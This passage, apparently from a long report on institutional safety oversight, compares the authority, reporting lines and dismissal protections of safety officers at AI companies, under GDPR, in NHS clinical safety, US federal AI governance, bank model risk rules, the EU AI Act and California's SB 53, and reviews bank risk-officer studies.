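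The gap in the classifiers reflects a lack of information more than a lack of authority. An executive who can refuse any launch will still approve one if the papers describe a working filter and nobody has checked that it is on. An assurance officer with access to the logs might have noticed the gap sooner. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not cover whether the safeguards worked.

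The disclosure also counts in favour of the policy, since it came from Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic had admitted to smaller breaches before. In 2024, for example, it reported finishing a round of tests three days late.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

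The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

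The public evidence does not show who was right. A company has good reasons to control who shares information about unreleased models, and a researcher who works with an outside tester needs to share some of it. If the rules about what to share were vague, both accounts could be mostly accurate.

The case does expose a gap in the framework. The framework describes what the Safety Advisory Group, the executives and the board may do, but they all depend on evidence from researchers lower down, who can lose their jobs. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% for its speak-up culture because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic got 90%, partly because it made that promise. Such a promise might not have helped the three, since OpenAI says it dismissed them for another reason.

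David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. One person's judgment of a culture is limited evidence, but Robinson was well placed to see how much the company's decisions depended on the reports. His resignation also shows that an adviser who cannot block a launch can only keep arguing, go along with it or leave.

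### Outside assessors with a desk in the building

Companies had long let outsiders test their models, usually on terms the companies set. In 2025 none of the twelve companies' frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. By the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both made agreements that went further.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes this as a voluntary commitment by the company and proposes that legislation provide for such evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research,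 Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | What control the company has over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's staff inside Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More than it has over METR |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | They may not disclose confidential information, but can otherwise publish their criticisms |
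| OpenAI's four assessors | What falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The power to ask for a delay could matter more than it seems. If an assessor finished a critical report on a Monday and OpenAI planned to launch the model that Thursday, a two-week delay would make the report useless for stopping the launch, even if its text were unchanged. Anthropic's Risk Report reviews have a similar weakness. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, but by then the chief executive and the RSO have already decided. Anthropic says it hopes to move the review earlier.

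Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request one of these reviews, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Outside reviewers therefore have more protection than most internal safety officers, whose salaries come from the company they assess.

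An earlier METR project shows how redaction can affect an independent report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published its findings on November 5. Anthropic provided internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers.

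McCandlish, who by then led much of Anthropic's safety work, wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He explained that a full account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a serious safety argument, but it also suits the company, and readers cannot judge how many of the redactions it justifies without seeing the missing text.

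According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October commentary published in thezvi, METR questioned the method of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. An assessor that only praised the company would be less useful to everyone, including Anthropic.

METR's November figures also bear on a decision inside Anthropic. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. One way to reach it is for the rate of progress to double, if automation is a plausible cause and still faster progress seems likely to follow. The two measures are not identical, but 1.9 is close enough to 2 for the choice of method to determine whether the threshold has been met.

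If a model crossed that threshold, any heavily redacted Risk Report covering it would require an outside review. Two weeks after METR published, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a machine-written summary of Financial Times reporting, stated that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. METR can publish its estimate and explain why it matters, but Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the RSO normally make the final decision on the risk assessment.

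## What powers and protections do laws and official rules give such officers?

AI companies can rewrite their own safety rules, but some specialist posts are harder to change because a law or official rule fixes part of the job. Several of these posts originally covered databases, hospital software or lending formulas, and now cover AI because it does the same work. Some of the rules protect officers from dismissal but give them no power to refuse anything, while others give them that power but little or no protection from dismissal.

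### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the strongest protection to the data protection officer, who checks how an organisation handles personal data. Public bodies must appoint one, and so must organisations whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. German law extends the requirement to private employers with at least 20 people who regularly process personal data by computer.

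Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, bars the employer from giving the officer instructions about her tasks and from dismissing or penalising her for performing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. The employer must also involve her early in every issue that concerns personal data, and give her access to the data and enough resources to do the job. These rules cover most of the features that make a post strong, although the employer still decides how much resourcing is enough.

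The officer has these protections but no command authority. A German lawyer's guide, Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, explains that she monitors and advises but cannot issue instructions. The invented hospital's discharge tool reads patient records, so the hospital would probably have to seek her advice in a formal assessment of the risks to patients' privacy. The head of medicine can still launch the tool if she objects. EU guidance recommends that the organisation record its reasons for rejecting her advice. That record could be awkward for him later, because she is also the contact for the data protection regulator, which can ban the processing. Her advice carries more weight than an ordinary adviser's because the regulator can act on it.

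Article 38 forbids an employer to dismiss the officer for doing her job, but not for unrelated reasons, and an employer who wants to be rid of her can usually find one. German law prevents much of this by requiring just cause for dismissal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the German rule in *Leistritz* in 2022, after a company had dismissed its officer in a restructuring and outsourced the work. The court held that a country may add such protection as long as it does not keep an officer in post who is unqualified or fails to do the job.

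The GDPR lets a data protection officer hold another post if it creates no conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU held that a conflict exists when the other post would have the officer decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. The case concerned a chip maker's data protection officer who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The company had removed him as officer at the regional regulator's request. National courts apply the CJEU's test to the facts, and Germany's Federal Labour Court later ruled that the company could remove him.

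By this test, an IT director who chooses the discharge tool and decides which records it reads could not also be the hospital's data protection officer, but a lawyer who only answers questions about the tool probably could. The test is also useful outside data protection because it depends on what a person decides, which their job title may not show.

Regulators have enforced the rule. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also headed the departments for compliance, risk management and audit. Those departments handle personal data, so the officer was checking his or her own decisions. In 2022 the Berlin authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a retail company whose officer also managed two firms that processed data for it.

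Many officers still lack what the law entitles them to. In 2023, 25 European regulators questioned organisations and their officers, and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the regulators, reported that some organisations had not appointed a required officer, and that some officers had too few resources, held conflicting jobs or had no regular access to top management. The replies came from questionnaires, so they are better evidence that these problems exist across Europe than of how common each one is.

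Organisations often give the data protection officer responsibility for AI as well. Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers* reports a survey for the software company Dastra in which 51% of respondents regarded AI compliance as that officer's job. Brandon Purcell, an analyst at Forrester, doubts that most of these officers know enough about AI to ask how a supplier trained and tested a model. The hospital's officer may be well placed to ask who can read the draft letters, but she is unlikely to know whether a 3% error rate is clinically acceptable.

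People in the business also disagree about whether such an officer needs a veto. Ryan Mangan, who founded a technology company, told the magazine that without "real veto power" an ethics lead risks being one more mid-level job title. Frank Buytendijk of Gartner, a research firm, prefers advisory boards because managers bring their dilemmas more readily to people who cannot take over their projects. His reasoning fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that authority can discourage a team from sharing information. The boards Buytendijk asked told him that organisations essentially never ignored their recommendations, but the boards were judging their own influence, and a board that recommends only what managers will accept would give the same answer.

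### Clinical safety officers in England

England has a post much closer to the invented hospital's safety officer. Two standards cover software that the National Health Service (NHS) uses in care. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that put the software into use. Both require a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety who assesses the risks and sets out the evidence in a safety case. Each organisation needs its own DCB0160 assessment, even if its neighbour has already assessed the same product, because the risks depend on how staff use it.

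On paper, the clinical safety officer has something close to concurrence. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) states that NHS organisations must not deploy a technology without DCB0160 assurance, and that a qualified clinical safety officer must carry out the assessment. An English hospital's officer could therefore hold up the discharge tool by declining to complete its safety case. But top management remains accountable for what the hospital deploys. The standards also don't give her the protection from dismissal that the GDPR gives a data protection officer, and she may hold almost any other job at the same time.

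In practice, hospitals often deploy software without the assessment. In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of the 204 that replied, 178 reported a total of 14,747 technologies in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its technologies. The figure was 17.3% across all technologies with usable data, because organisations with many technologies tended to have assured a smaller share. About 70% of technologies had no documented assurance.

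These figures are self-reported and measure paperwork. A well-tested system may lack a safety case, and a hospital can produce a worthless one by filling in a template. Years without a reported problem are also weak evidence that a system is safe. A coding error in a common heart disease risk calculator lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people.

Lack of time explains part of the shortfall. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, summarises the same researchers' 2026 follow-up in *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*. The follow-up found that NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The first study found an average of 107 technologies per trust. At 220 working days a year, that leaves each technology under three days of an officer's time annually, including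 all updates. The real figure is probably lower, because the replies suggested that most officers did the work on top of another job. In 11 organisations the duty belonged to a senior leader such as the chief nurse, who has the standing to stop a launch but hardly any time to assess whether that is necessary.

The officers also need confidence to challenge senior people, especially during procurement, and their training typically lasts 9 to 12 hours. Patient Safety Learning's *Digital clinical safety in the UK, an open and informed position* (2025) summarises a 2024 survey in which clinical safety officers complained of too little capacity and too little support from senior leaders. These problems are hard to separate from a lack of authority. A hospital that took its officer's veto seriously would presumably pay for more of her time, since every launch would have to wait for her approval.

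Nobody outside the hospital routinely checks, either. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must still only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe the standards as legal requirements. An amendment in force since July 2025 makes it possible to require compliance, and another, from February 2026, extends that to suppliers. Both are likely to matter only once NHS England revises the standards.

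All 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted to keep the standards mandatory, and participants repeatedly called the current means of enforcement insufficient. They also found the standards' coverage of AI inadequate. A consultation on the revision closed on September 11, 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*. Thirteen organisations reported that they had fully assured everything they used. No trust among them used more than 50 technologies, so full compliance is at least possible for a hospital of moderate size.

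### Chief AI officers in the US government

Federal chief AI officers can excuse their agency from safety requirements, a power that neither European post includes. President Biden's administration created the post, and by July 2024 at least 57 agencies had filled it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration kept the post through memo M-25-21, dated April 3, 2025.

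The memo, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires every agency head to appoint a chief AI officer. The officer serves as the head's senior adviser on AI and must be senior enough to deal regularly with the agency's leaders. The memo does not specify whom the officer reports to or restrict the officer's dismissal. If a new person takes the post, the agency only has to notify OMB within 30 days.

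The officer's main powers concern "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and let people appeal. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lets the officer waive one of these requirements if she finds in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. She cannot delegate the decision. She must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and she can revoke it at any time.

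Agencies must have other trained officials, at the lowest appropriate level, decide whether to accept the remaining risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the outcome of the work. Before an official accepts the risk, an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment. This division of responsibility is close to the one suggested earlier for the hospital.

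The memo does not clearly give the chief AI officer authority to stop a running system on her own. If a high-impact system breaks the rules, the agency must safely discontinue it, but the memo does not specify who gives the order. She can act indirectly by revoking a waiver that a system depends on, which forces the agency to meet the waived requirement or switch the system off.

The Columbia investigators wanted the people who grant waivers to have no responsibility for schedule, but the chief AI officer must promote the use of AI as well as oversee it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose success depends on how much AI her agency adopts has a reason to see every requirement as an obstacle.

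Many chief AI officers also run their agency's technology. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched the websites of 266 agencies in October 2024 and found 80 that named their chief AI officer. Of those officers, 89% already held another important post. Chief information officers, who usually buy and run an agency's computer systems, made up 29% of the group, and chief data officers made up 15%. The 2025 memo explicitly allows both combinations for anyone with significant expertise in AI.

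Giving the chief information officer both posts has advantages, because that officer already has staff, a budget and a seat at senior meetings. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that asked Congress for money to support a separate office requested an average of $270,000, enough for only a very small team. But under the test the CJEU applied to data protection officers, a chief information officer who had chosen an AI system could hardly also decide which safeguards to waive for it.

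So far the waiver power has mattered less than expected. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Labor Department had paused or ended any use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 systems and withdrew four from active use. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update.

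FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department issued one that excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool should not have needed a waiver, because the department had classed it as not high-impact. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Some agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying systems instead. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a system that manages records. Those decisions may well be right, since an office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system removes every requirement, while a waiver removes only those it names and needs the chief AI officer's signature. NASA's managers similarly reclassified foam strikes. The memo does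 let a chief AI officer overrule colleagues and return a system to the high-impact category, which may turn out to be the officer's most useful power.

NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but the agency's published inventory listed the independent review of that system as incomplete.

### "Effective challenge" in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, and a wrong model can lose them a lot of money. Since 2011, American regulators have expected banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". The regulators have tried to describe the qualities of a good challenger without creating a post for one.

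The version now in force is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three regulators issued together on April 17, 2026. It defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to get the model changed. Under this definition, a reviewer who correctly predicts that a lending model will fail but is ignored has not provided effective challenge.

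The 2011 guidance was more specific about how to achieve this. It tied good challenge to separation from the model's developers, well-designed pay and explicit authority. It also called for the staff who control model risk to have the power to restrict a model's use. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the new guidance a notable shift from that detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority. The new text mentions conflicts between reporting lines, but says the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure.

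Dalton's factories showed that a separate reporting line does not guarantee accurate reports, and a small team of model experts may do better work alongside the developers than in another building. But regulators still expect challengers to have standing and influence, and it is hard to see how they could have either if a bank gave them no authority and let the developers' boss set their pay. Landier and colleagues' model of traders and risk managers suggests that pay alone can make a formal veto ineffective.

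The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor control of models makes the bank unsafe or breaks a law. Banks may also use a model before anyone has validated it if the business need is urgent and they take extra care.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. Its provisions on effective challenge therefore cover a bank's older lending formula but not the AI agent that discusses the loan with the customer. Regulators leave each bank to decide how to govern the agent.

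### People who oversee high-risk AI in the EU

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that, as far as is appropriate, these people can ignore or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

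The authority the Act requires for overseers comes closer to stop authority than anything in the GDPR. However, the overseer need not be a safety specialist, and at a company that screens applicants with AI, it could be an ordinary recruiter. Suppose the tool rejects 200 people and she reinstates 40 of them. She has used the authority the Act requires, but her manager may notice only that she fills vacancies more slowly than her colleagues. The Act does not set her reporting line or give her special protection from dismissal, and it leaves the employer free to organise the work.

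The organisation must also suspend a high-risk system and tell the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights. As with the British military's duty to halt, the law does not specify which employee decides.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. There is no evidence yet of how much authority overseers will have in practice.

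### Rules for companies that build frontier AI

The AI Act has separate rules for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

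The code's chapter on safety divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts, which closely resemble the three lines model with a board on top:

| Responsibility | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Owning the risks | Executives who run research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer |
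| Giving assurance that it is adequate | The head of internal audit or an equivalent |

A company counts as meeting the measure if it follows this pattern, under which the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic made its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, could therefore not fill this role while serving as chief science officer. Anthropic could give the role to someone else or try to show that a different arrangement works as well.

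The code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and not to retaliate against workers who report severe risks to the authorities. But it does not give the monitoring executive a veto. Her duty is to support and monitor, and the company may leave the decision to release a model to the executives responsible for the risk.

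California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, leaves companies more freedom. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance and how they review their risk assessments before deploying a model. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law doesn't require any particular officer, so a company could comply with an advisory group, a powerful safety chief or neither, as long as it described the arrangement truthfully and kept to it.

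SB 53 is stronger on protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or deal with the risk of the most serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and normally inform directors and senior officers every quarter.

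If a worker shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This makes it harder for an employer to use another reason as a pretext. However, the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had disagreed with the company about communication with METR, which the law does not clearly cover.

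In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed extending the protections to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. An internal officer with no veto could then contact officials who have the power to stop the model. Data protection officers already have an outside authority of this kind to contact.

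The panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. At a hearing in October, a METR employee said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work would continue. The panel's proposals are only recommendations, and the legislature could not take up new bills until December 7.

### How the posts compare

The table shows what the rules themselves guarantee. An employer can always give an officer more, and ordinary employment law may protect her too.

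| Post | Who must have one | Reports to | Can she block or stop? | Is dismissal restricted? | May she hold a conflicting post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | Public bodies, and organisations that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale | The highest level of management | No; the regulator can | Yes, for doing her job; German law also requires just cause | No |
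| Clinical safety officer in England | Makers and users of health software for the NHS | Not fixed | She can withhold the safety case that deployment is supposed to need | No special protection | No specific ban; most do the work alongside another job |
| US federal chief AI officer | Every federal agency | Not fixed; advises the agency head | She can refuse or revoke waivers; no clear power to stop a system | No special protection | Yes; the rules allow a chief information or data officer |
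| Bank model reviewer | No named post; the guidance matters mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets | Not fixed | No stated veto; needs enough influence to get changes made | No special protection | The bank should address conflicts |
| Overseer of high-risk AI in the EU | Organisations that use such systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not fixed | Yes, she can override the output or interrupt the system | No special protection | No specific ban |
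| Risk-monitoring executive under the EU code | Signatories that follow the code's standard pattern | Not fixed, but she is an executive herself | No stated veto | No special protection for the post; companies must not retaliate for reports to the authorities | She may not run research or products |
| Safety staff under California's SB 53 | No named post | Not fixed | No | Yes, for protected reports | No specific ban |

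## Does the reporting line change what happens?

Lawmakers and investigators often assume that it matters whom a specialist reports to. The GDPR requires data protection officers to report directly to the highest level of management, and the Columbia investigators wanted NASA's safety staff outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. This assumption is plausible, because a superior who controls someone's pay and promotion can punish unwelcome advice. But it is hard to test, since few organisations publish their reporting lines and serious accidents are rare. The best data come from banks, because the financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit hundreds of them at once and the listed ones had to publish their losses.

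### Risk officers in the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer tracks how much the bank could lose and tries to keep that amount within limits. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how American banks organised this work in 2006 with how well they performed between July 2007 and December 2008. They had data on 372 banks, but could establish the risk officer's reporting line at only 85, most of them large. An investor in the average bank among the 85 lost 26% over those 18 months.

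| Whom the risk officer reported to | Number of banks | Share return compared with the 72 | Return on equity compared with the 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 7 | 24 percentage points higher | 10 points higher |
| The chief executive | 6 | 28 points lower | 17 points lower |
| Neither | 72 | | |

These estimates allow for differences in the banks' size, capital, lending and several other features. If a typical bank turned $100 into $74, a similar bank would have turned it into about $98 if its risk officer reported to the board, and about $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues think chief executives and risk officers want different things. A chief executive pursuing growth may give a subordinate's warnings too little attention.

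The gap is very large, but it depends on 13 banks. At the 95% confidence level, the advantage of reporting to the board could be from 7 to 41 points, and the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive from almost nothing to 55. The pattern held up in several checks, including using a longer crisis period and allowing for how each bank had done in the 1998 crisis, but these mostly reused the same few banks, so two or three unusual banks could have affected all the results.

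The comparison with the other 72 banks is also puzzling. According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks before the crisis had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the chief financial officer. An officer who reports directly to the chief executive should be in a stronger position, yet the banks with such officers did worse. The chief executives may have suppressed the warnings, or the six banks may already have been taking more risk and appointed a senior officer for that reason.

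Other signs of status made little difference. Banks whose risk officer sat on the executive board had no better share returns than the rest, and all six officers who reported to the chief executive sat on that board. Banks with a dedicated risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. The study estimated that a committee had to meet about seven times a year before a bank did better with one than without one, and the average committee met four times.

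The usual marks of a good board did not help either. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and on some estimates did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. A risk officer who reported directly to such a board could be answering to the people who most wanted him to allow those risks.

Another limit of the study is that it uses share prices, which measure what shareholders lost and are only loosely related to whether anyone enforced the bank's own risk limits. Aebi and colleagues add that a stronger risk officer may cost a bank some profit in normal years, so a study of a crisis shows the arrangement at its best.

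Reporting to the board may have advantages, but risk officers now usually report to the chief executive. Bank Director's *When do you need a chief risk officer* cites a survey in which 81% of respondents said their bank's risk officer reported directly to the chief executive.

### The strength of the whole risk function

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers a larger sample: 72 American bank holding companies, which own banks and sometimes other financial businesses, from 1995 to 2010. In 2007 these companies held 78% of the assets in the US banking system.

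The study gave each company a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, based on six items: whether there is a chief risk officer, whether that officer is an executive, whether the officer is among the five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with financial experience, and whether the committee meets more often than average. The score therefore measures the officer's rank and the board's attention, which people often mean by an officer's "place", but it does not include the reporting line.

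The main measure of danger is the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of days in a year, about 12 trading days, and it averaged 4.7%. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference, had falls that were 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method. That would reduce a 4.7% fall to between 4.1% and 4.4%, a useful but modest improvement. During the crisis, companies that had scored well beforehand also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

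The larger of the two estimates comes from comparing each company with itself in other years. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a company, such as a cautious tradition, and makes the result more convincing than a simple ranking of banks. Individual banks don't always fit the pattern. Before the crisis, JPMorgan Chase scored 1.18 and Citigroup, which later needed a government rescue, scored 0.48. But Wachovia scored 0.83, above the average of about 0.67, and lost so much that it had to sell itself to Wells Fargo.

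Ellul and Yerramilli also tested which part of the score mattered. In the crisis years, the lower share price risk and smaller share of bad loans were associated mainly with a better risk committee, and the higher profits mainly with a better-paid risk officer. When they compared each company with itself over the whole period, neither part had a clear effect alone. An alternative score that included whether management's main risk committee reported to the board gave similar results, which neither confirms nor rules out an effect of reporting lines.

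A senior risk officer can even make a bank take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that after appointing chief risk officers, banks went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that regulators had hoped the officers would restrain. The University of Toronto describes the sample as the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010.

They offer two explanations. Many risk officers arrived intending to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives looked like a good way to do it. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that these officers came to see the bank's safety margin as money wasted from the shareholders' point of view. Other managers may also have become less careful because somebody else was now in charge of risk.

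This finding is a reason not to assume that a powerful officer will use the power to say no. If the hospital's safety officer has a target for how many wards adopt AI, a direct line to the board may only speed up the discharge tool's launch. The finding does not flatly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured the strength of the whole risk function rather than the appointment of one officer, and found no clear link between a strong function and derivatives trading during the crisis.

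### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Organisations choose their reporting lines, which makes nearly all of this evidence hard to interpret. Suppose 100 hospitals use the discharge tool, and the reporting line has no effect on the letters. Fifty hospitals have careful managers, and 2% of their letters are faulty. The other fifty are careless, and 4% of their letters are faulty. The safety officer reports to the board in forty of the careful hospitals but in only ten of the careless ones.

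Suppose the reporting line prevents no errors, but careful managers both produce better letters and give the safety officer a line to the board. A researcher would still find that 2.4% of letters were faulty in hospitals with that line and 3.6% in the others, and might wrongly conclude that the line prevents a third of the errors.

The bias can also run the other way. Hospitals may appoint the strongest officers because they use AI for the most dangerous work. They could then have more accidents than other hospitals even if the officers prevented many, and a simple comparison would make a useful post look harmful. The six banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive may be an example.

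Ellul and Yerramilli looked for both patterns in what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks match their risk controls to their dangers, those that suffered most should have strengthened their controls most. Instead, the banks with the worst falls in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years and improved them no faster than other banks. This fits the other explanation, that some banks are simply more cautious than others, which would make strong risk officers look better than they are.

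Ellul and Yerramilli then tried to isolate the part of a bank's score that did not come from its own attitude to risk. They predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, and the results still held. This method works only if the other banks' changes had no separate connection with the bank's later risk. That assumption is reasonable but impossible to prove, since banks of similar size often have similar customers and regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that a strong risk function and a bank's changing appetite for risk probably both matter and are very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable method and acknowledge that they found no valid way to rule out hidden causes.

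A law that forces organisations to change offers a better test, because it also affects those that would not have chosen to change. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats this requirement as a natural experiment. It also notes that such a law might achieve nothing, because a bank can appoint the officer and fill in the forms while treating the requirement as a nuisance.

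But this experiment cannot show whether it is better for the risk officer to report to the board or to the chief executive. The rule introduced the risk committee and the risk officer together, and it has the officer report to both the committee and the chief executive, so the experiment can only test whether the reform as a whole works.

### Texas City and the line to the chief executive

Outside banking, the best-known argument for moving specialists' reporting lines comes from the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

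The sociologist Andrew Hopkins advised the US Chemical Safety Board on its investigation, according to the Australian National University's *Emeritus Professor Andrew Hopkins*, and wrote a book about the accident, *Failure to Learn*. He blamed much of the accident on how BP was organised. The company gave its site managers wide freedom and judged them largely on financial results. Specialists in process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks, worked for those managers. A specialist who objected to a site manager's decision to save money on equipment could appeal only to the manager's superiors, who had asked for the savings.

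Hopkins therefore wants specialists to have their own reporting line. The process safety engineer at a refinery would report to a more senior specialist outside the site, and so on up to an executive who reports directly to the chief executive. The site manager would still run the refinery, but could no longer decide the engineer's promotion. Specialists could also pass bad news to the top without going through each manager it might embarrass.

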